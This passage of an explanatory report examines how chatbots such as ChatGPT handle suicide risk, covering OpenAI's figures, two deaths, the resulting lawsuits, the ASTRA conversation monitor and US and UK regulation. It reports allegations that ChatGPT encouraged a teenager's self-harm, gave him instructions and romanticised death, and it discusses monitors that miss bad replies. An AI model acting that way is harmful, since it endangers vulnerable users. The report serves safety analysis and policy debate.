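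The two-detector estimate works only if the detectors fail independently. Vague hints are hard for both to detect, so the true number would probably be higher than seven. A random sample is the better method because it doesn't need that assumption. But the two-detector estimate costs much less, and a high result would be an early warning.

### OpenAI's own figures

In an October 2025 report, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this would be over 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users. In the same report, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

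The report gives less information about what happened to these people. OpenAI estimated that an update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, a large difference when more than a million people are at risk each week. Clinicians who rated replies to hard cases found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The compliance figures all measure how well ChatGPT follows OpenAI's own definition of a good reply.

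OpenAI also publishes system cards, which are reports on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Scores can't always be compared across cards. For example, OpenAI's score for intent to self-harm rose from 0.874 to 0.933 between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, but a month later, in the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI gave both versions 0.893. A change in the test conversations or the grader could explain the difference.

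The GPT-5.1 card also shows that a new version can be better in one area and worse in another. GPT-5.1 Instant's score for intent to self-harm rose to 0.909, but its score for conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania fell from 0.944 to 0.883, so a user in a manic episode may have been worse off after the update.

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Two months later, it reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. Because a score above 95% can't rise by half, the two tests evidently measured different things.

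Part of the 2026 update addresses risk that emerges over separate conversations, such as when a man mentions sleeplessness on Monday and giving away his guitar on Wednesday. A separate model writes short factual notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, safe replies about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so ChatGPT may sometimes treat a user as at risk because of something they never said.

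OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, which are closer to the cases that detectors tend to miss. These tests, like OpenAI's earlier ones, use deliberately difficult examples, so the scores can show whether a model handles hard cases better than its predecessor, but not how many of the people who tell ChatGPT they are planning suicide get a dangerous reply.

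OpenAI could estimate that number with the method described for Ash. Clinicians would read a random sample of real conversations, with users' consent, and publish how many contained risk and how many went wrong.

### Two deaths

Sophie Rottenberg, a former health policy analyst, died in February 2025. She had told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and she began to talk about depression a few months before her death. Months after she died, a friend found her conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot played a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the nearly 1,800-page log.

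The log makes this case unusually well documented. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her, though nobody knows whether she contacted it. If researchers had checked only for crisis resources, as in the Ash audit, they would have counted that conversation as a success. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human, not just a suggestion. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, but the log alone can't confirm this. She and her husband decided not to sue.

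Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Public knowledge of his conversations with ChatGPT comes largely from their complaint, which presents one side. According to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the complaint says that he started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, and alleges that it later encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions.

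Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the complaint's claim that ChatGPT had become the teenager's "confidant and therapist". His parents also allege that OpenAI could have blocked the dangerous conversations, as it does requests for copyrighted material, or sent them to human reviewers, but chose not to. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

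On the day the family sued, OpenAI said that human reviewers examined conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, and could inform the police. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. OpenAI later introduced alerts to parents and trusted contacts.

Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports OpenAI's response to a wrongful death suit over an American teenager, whom the article doesn't name. The company denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Even if it had, ChatGPT could still have done harm, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give a dangerous answer in another. OpenAI itself has described this failure.

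### The state of the lawsuits

On 3 February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) combined 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, into one coordinated proceeding so that a single judge could manage them and avoid contradictory rulings. Some plaintiffs are relatives of people who died, while others say that ChatGPT harmed them psychologically. OpenAI supported the coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a judge was assigned.

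By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, which also reports that the litigation could last for years. Eight state attorneys general announced separate suits on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of a range of illegal conduct, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

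By 1 December, the coordinated group before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because under strict product liability a maker can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so this rule doesn't apply. The families answer that OpenAI's design choices put emotional closeness ahead of safety, and that these choices are defects. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

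One of the newest complaints concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. It alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT romanticised death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. Romanticising death, if it happened, was an intolerable failure by almost any standard. The allegation about not ending the conversation is more debatable, because an abrupt ending may itself hurt a suicidal person. A ruling that required companies to end such conversations could therefore cause harm too.

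The lawsuits may also produce evidence that no researcher has been able to get. During discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect terabytes of data. If internal test results and full conversation logs became public, outsiders could check the allegations against them.

### What a death can and can't show about cause

A single conversation log can prove that a chatbot's safeguards failed. If the log shows the chatbot encouraging a user to die, the developer doesn't need a statistical study before fixing the fault. A log can also show how a failure developed, for example if the chatbot responded well for weeks and then began expressing the same hopelessness as the user. Testers can turn that sequence into a new test.

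A chat log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. If someone confides only in ChatGPT, the log could look the same whether they are hiding their thoughts from other people because of ChatGPT or using ChatGPT because they already found it impossible to tell anyone.

When someone dies by suicide after using a chatbot, the death doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly nine deaths per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 900 million users had the same rate, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have discussed their distress with it.

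By the same calculation, the small number of lawsuits is no reason for reassurance. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, about 800 more people would die each year, and nobody could identify them by reading individual cases. A 1% reduction would prevent about 800 deaths a year, none of which would appear in court records.

The known cases are also a biased sample. A case becomes known only if the family finds the conversations, understands them and decides to speak publicly. Rottenberg's parents learned of her conversations only because a friend asked to see her laptop. Cases with shocking messages are more likely to reach a lawyer than cases in which a chatbot responded blandly to a hint of suicide risk, although bland responses may be far more common.

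A court must decide only whether ChatGPT probably contributed to one person's death, and a detailed chat log and testimony from people who knew the person could support a reasonable answer. To measure the effect on all users, researchers would need to follow large numbers of consenting people and link their chatbot use to hospital and death records. A company could also test a new safeguard by giving it to a random half of users first and comparing how many in each half contact a crisis service.

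### Continuous monitoring

An audit like Ash's covers two months of one product's use. Continuous monitoring repeats the check on regular samples of conversations, so the company notices when an update, a new slang term or a broken link makes failures more common.

Suppose a company reviews 100 conversations involving risk each week, and its chatbot normally fails in 1% of them. The company investigates whenever it finds four or more failures in a week. At the normal failure rate, this would happen in about 2% of weeks. If an update raised the failure rate to 5%, the company would have about a 74% chance of noticing in the first week and a 93% chance within two weeks. To find 100 conversations involving risk, it would have to search about 2,500 a week if 4% of all conversations involve risk, or about 67,000 if 0.15% do, which only software can do.

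*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes ASTRA, a program that checks chatbot conversations for safety problems. Researchers at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago designed it to work independently of the chatbot it monitors. It gives a whole conversation to a version of GPT-5, which decides whether each of eight problems is present. Four concern the user, such as signs of self-harm, and four concern the chatbot, such as responding badly to those signs.

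To test ASTRA, three clinicians wrote 100 conversations of roughly 15 to 60 turns. They made about half of the problems obvious and half subtle, and included some conversations with no problems. Two people labelled each conversation independently, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives ASTRA's results for five of the eight problems, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Problem | Sensitivity | Specificity |
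|---|---|---|
| User shows signs of self-harm | 100% (84–100%) | 100% (95–100%) |
| User shows signs of wanting to harm others | 94% (71–100%) | 98% (92–100%) |
| Chatbot responds badly to thoughts of self-harm | 74% (54–90%) | 100% (95–100%) |
| Chatbot responds badly to thoughts of harming others | 93% (68–100%) | 99% (94–100%) |
| Chatbot is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% (46–85%) | 99% (93–100%) |

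ASTRA detected every user who showed signs of self-harm, but it missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to thoughts of self-harm. The second result matters more to a company checking whether its chatbot is failing. If ASTRA reported 74 bad responses in a month, the best estimate of the true number would be 100, with a confidence interval of about 82 to 137.

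The perfect scores are also based on few cases. About 21 conversations contained signs of self-harm, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. The results don't rule out a specificity of 95%, which would produce about 50,000 false alarms in a million conversations with a general-purpose chatbot.

After the first 50 conversations, the researchers revised ASTRA's instructions to cover potential harm to minors. Its sensitivity to rude or inappropriate replies was 79% on those conversations and 55% on the next 50. The numbers are too small to show that the revision caused the drop, but a company should retest its monitor whenever it changes the monitor's instructions or model. Otherwise, if the monitor starts missing more bad replies, the company might think the chatbot has become safer.

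Microsoft's standard content filter might have blocked conversations about suicide before ASTRA could assess them, so the researchers replaced it with one that allowed such language. They have so far tested ASTRA only on finished, invented conversations. The results therefore show that it could help with audits, but not that it could detect danger in time for someone to step in.

Clinicians would still need to read every conversation the monitor flags and a random sample of the rest. Users' complaints, reports from relatives and the outcomes of alerts can reveal harm that isn't visible in a transcript. An outside organisation could run the same checks only if the company gave it access to conversations. Without that access or a legal duty to report incidents, the public depends on what the company chooses to publish.

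## What do regulators and laws require?

Most companies whose chatbots people turn to in distress don't have to prove to a regulator before release that the product recognises suicide risk. Medical device law can require this proof, but only for products intended to diagnose or treat an illness. California and New York require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, but neither state specifies how well it must work.

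### When a chatbot is a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that the agency can infer this intended use from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. A chatbot sold as a treatment for major depression is a device, but the same chatbot sold as help with everyday stress may not be, because Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

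Some products meet the definition, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules because it considers the risk low. The agency calls this policy enforcement discretion. One such product is an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day".

The FDA doesn't currently oversee general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to MedTech Dive. Slingshot AI presents its chatbot, Ash, as a wellness product and tells users that Ash can't diagnose them. A company can therefore avoid medical device regulation by not claiming to treat anyone, even if suicidal people use its chatbot.

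Critics think intended use is the wrong test for this technology. Drawing on their research, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that everyday chatbot use complicates the concept of intended use. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the FDA that wellness and medical products overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (2025) takes the opposite view and warns that the FDA could bring many useful wellness apps under its broad oversight.

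The critics are right that a maker's intention doesn't show who is in danger. But if actual use determined what counts as a medical device, almost any program that can hold a conversation would qualify, and the FDA would have to review everything ChatGPT does, including how it handles suicide. The states have avoided this problem by passing laws that apply to a particular behaviour, such as responding to suicidal statements.

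If a chatbot is regulated as a medical device, its US manufacturer must also report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days, to the FDA. The maker of a wellness chatbot has no such duty under device law.

### The committee's hypothetical patient

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative mental health devices on 6 November 2025. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, so the committee's advice doesn't directly concern ChatGPT.

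The FDA asked members to imagine an adult with major depression who is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy. A doctor prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records several requests for such a product:

- The statistical analysis of a trial should take account of false negatives and adverse events.
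- The patient and clinician should have a plan, made beforehand, for what to do if symptoms get worse.
- Developers could add a "single tap" button that connects the user with more support, including emergency services where appropriate.
- Monitoring after release should follow trends over time and check that the product hasn't drifted from its intended use.

According to the minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), committee members wanted trials to report "false-negative rates for safety events", which would include missed suicide risk, but they did not propose a maximum rate. They also wanted trials to begin with clinicians supervising the chatbot.

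The button would help only people willing to press it, and clinicians might ignore alerts. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore alerts when they are frequent.

Members grew more worried as the FDA changed the scenario. They thought selling the chatbot without a prescription could be acceptable only for mild depression, and only with strong evidence that it worked as well as a supervised version. They considered it even riskier to let the chatbot diagnose people who had never seen a clinician, since current systems couldn't reliably detect suicidality or rule out other illnesses. When the FDA asked about a chatbot for depressed children, Law360 reports, the committee sat in silence until one member said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say."

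Outside speakers disagreed about how much should be settled before a chatbot is released. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI thought existing FDA policy was sufficient for wellness chatbots. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen wanted developers to study changes in a model's behaviour before authorisation, because he thought the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Two speakers from MIT proposed that the FDA require an interface through which independent researchers could test each chatbot in simulated crises. Researchers could then repeat a company's tests, but they wouldn't learn what happens to real users.

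### Independence and consequence

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers all generative AI devices, not only those for mental health. According to the agency's web page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

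The paper proposes rating each function of a device on two axes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, describes them in detail. The first axis is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information that doesn't point to any particular action, such as a risk score for heart disease. The higher levels are, in order, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and action without supervision. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

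Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only supplies words. By the same reasoning, a device that advises a suicidal person whether to seek help tonight would rank near the severe end. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rating. The FDA would also judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, since a chat that begins with general information may end with advice to act.

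Several of the proposed tests match the failures that researchers have found in mental health chatbots. Testers would measure how long a device takes to escalate as an encounter develops, and would count both too little and too much escalation as failures. They would also count frequent refusals against it. They would repeat and reword prompts, run long conversations, and test the product that users receive, not the underlying model.

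Manufacturers would set their acceptance criteria before testing, and the graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician.

The FDA has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this because a trial covers only one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures that no trial predicted. This argument holds for later updates, but monitoring detects a missed suicide risk only after somebody has been left without help. It is therefore a poor substitute for tests that could have been run with simulated patients before release.

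*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, or which functions count as devices. The last omission matters most for mental health, because the grid wouldn't apply to a product that isn't a device. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

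More than 500 comments followed, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups of healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telemedicine group ATA Action also asked for manufacturers to be accountable, and for joint federal and state "sandboxes", which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

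The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. It agrees that the FDA should consider both excessive and insufficient escalation. It opposes treating a product as riskier merely because patients use it directly, and argues that the path from the output to a clinical decision matters more. But when someone uses a chatbot alone, there may be no clinician to make that decision.

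### What the FDA has authorised, and a pilot for the rest

The FDA has not authorised a generative AI device for any mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker published by an app company, found none among the 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list when checked in September 2026. The digital mental health products the FDA has authorised are narrower. Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms*, describes a recent one, a prescription app for adults with schizophrenia who are also under a clinician's care.

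Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI devices in other fields of medicine. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had authorised none. Innolitics counts UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model to talk to patients but follows a fixed protocol. The sources seem to disagree about whether a device counts as generative AI if it uses a language model for conversation but conventional rules for decisions.

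A pilot called TEMPO, which the FDA announced in December 2025, lets manufacturers ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect and share data from real use. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, and it lists depression as a possible condition for the devices to address. The devices must serve patients in a Medicare programme that pays for improved outcomes.

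Limbic was the FDA pilot's first participant with an AI-led mental health product. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes Unpacked, a service in which an AI voice gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to people with depression or anxiety. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews the sessions, receives safety alerts in real time and can take over. This is much closer to MindSpot's staffed clinic than to a downloaded chatbot, so good results wouldn't show that the AI is safe without a clinician.

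The pilot's legal basis is uncertain. FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) questions whether the FDA may let some devices onto the market without authorisation while requiring it for similar devices outside the pilot.

### Crisis protocols in California and New York

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. Both apply to chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, whether or not the maker claims they provide treatment. California's definition covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which arguably includes general-purpose chatbots. Both laws exempt customer service bots and some other systems.

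New York requires companies that provide AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm. If the chatbot detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. It must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 in penalties for each day of violation.

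California requires a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and that refers users who express any of these to a crisis service. Companies must publish the details on their websites. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

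It is unclear whether a single missed case breaks California's law. An injured user could argue that the protocol has to provide a referral whenever someone expresses suicidal thoughts, so each missed referral is a violation. The company could answer that it maintained a protocol, as the law requires, and that no detector is perfect. New York's phrase "reasonable efforts" leaves more room for the company's argument.

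From 1 July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued in the previous calendar year. The reports must also describe the companies' protocols for responding to suicidal ideation and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicidal ideation or actions with users. The office will publish data from the reports. New York's law does not require such reports.

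A count of referrals is a poor measure of reliability. If every alarm from the detector in the earlier example produced a referral, the company would report about 2,200 referrals per million conversations at the strict threshold, 11,410 at the middle one and 51,410 at the loose one. A high count could mean that many users are at risk or that the detector reacts to jokes. None of these totals would show how many at-risk people the detector missed.

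California requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This is the closest either state comes to a quality standard, but the law doesn't define the phrase. A company could cite a published questionnaire, a validated classifier or a benchmark, and these can give very different results.

### Other states and the United Kingdom

Illinois went further than California and New York in August 2025 by prohibiting AI from providing therapy. Licensed professionals there may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but not to communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions alone. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada forbids companies to claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. These laws restrict what companies may offer and advertise, but they do little for someone who mentions suicide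 to a chatbot that isn't presented as a therapist.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to requiring a test. It gives companies a defence against certain legal claims if they file a written policy with the state and follow it. The policy must describe testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. It must also provide for a real-time response to an acute risk of physical harm. But the defence is optional. The state has not specified how to measure the risk of therapy with a therapist, and researchers haven't measured it on a large scale.

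State legislators remain active. Fierce Healthcare reports that a number of states are introducing measures to curb autonomous AI therapy.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also looks first at what the maker intends the product to do. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, a product is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its software does enough to serve that purpose, beyond presenting information. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare their own compliance, but an independent body must assess devices in class IIa and above. Limbic was the first company to get a class IIa certificate for a mental health AI product.

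Medical device makers in Great Britain generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the MHRA, or 10 if someone has died. As in the United States, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot with no stated medical purpose has no such duty under device law.

### What the texts leave unmeasured

None of these texts sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum time for responding to a person in danger.

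| Text | Detection rate | Time to respond to the user | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | None | None | The FDA judges the evidence for each product it reviews |
| FDA discussion paper | None | None, but testers would measure time to escalation | Proposed, with criteria that the maker sets beforehand |
| California SB 243 | None | None | None specified, apart from "evidence-based methods" |
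| New York | None | Referral on detection | None |
| Utah | None | "Real time" for acute physical danger, under the optional defence | Required for the defence, with no pass mark |
| Illinois | None | None | None |
| UK device rules | None | None | Independent assessment from class IIa upwards |

The numbers in these laws concern only penalties, reminders and reports to regulators. New York law, for example, specifies how often a company must remind users that its chatbot isn't human, but sets no limit on how many suicidal users the chatbot may miss.

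### Should the law fix numbers?

If the law requires only a protocol, very different products can comply. One company's detector might miss one in 20 conversations that show suicide risk and another's might miss half, yet both companies could publish a protocol and display the 988 crisis line number. The second company saves money and faces little legal risk unless someone sues. A required detection rate would give developers a target before release. Without one, courts may have to decide, after a death, what "reasonable efforts" means.

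But a detection rate is meaningful only for a specified test, because the same model can do very well on one test and badly on another, as GPT-5.5 did. A legislature that required 95% detection would also have to say who writes the conversations, who decides which ones contain risk, and which languages and age groups they represent. If companies could make these choices, a company could test its chatbot on 59 easy conversations, miss none, and claim 95% detection with 95% confidence.

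A law that set only a minimum detection rate could also make chatbots worse, because a company fined only for missed cases would tolerate far more false alarms. The law would also need to limit false alarms, and perhaps how often chatbots end conversations abruptly.

Fixed numbers also become outdated quickly, because developers can train a model to pass a known test within months, while a legislature may take years to revise a statute. The Chamber of Commerce warns that sharp boundaries encourage manufacturers to design products that fall outside a regulated category instead of reducing the risk. A company that has met an official standard may also use that to defend itself against legal claims. Abrams fears that FDA authorisation could make it harder for injured people to get compensation for this reason.

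These objections are strong reasons not to write a detection rate into a statute now. They apply much less to numerical requirements that software can check without clinical judgement, such as how long a flagged case may wait for a human reviewer or how often a company must test its crisis phone numbers. They also aren't reasons against making companies measure their detection rates. A state could require companies to have outside clinicians check a random sample of unflagged conversations, and to publish the results. A regulator could then use several companies' results to set a pass mark, and revise it without new legislation.

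This would cost more than counting referrals, and the sample might not represent everyone because some users would refuse to let a stranger read their conversations. Small companies would also need a cheaper option, perhaps a shared set of simulated patients that an independent body runs and regularly replaces. A law can simply forbid the worst failures, such as encouraging someone to die, without specifying a rate.
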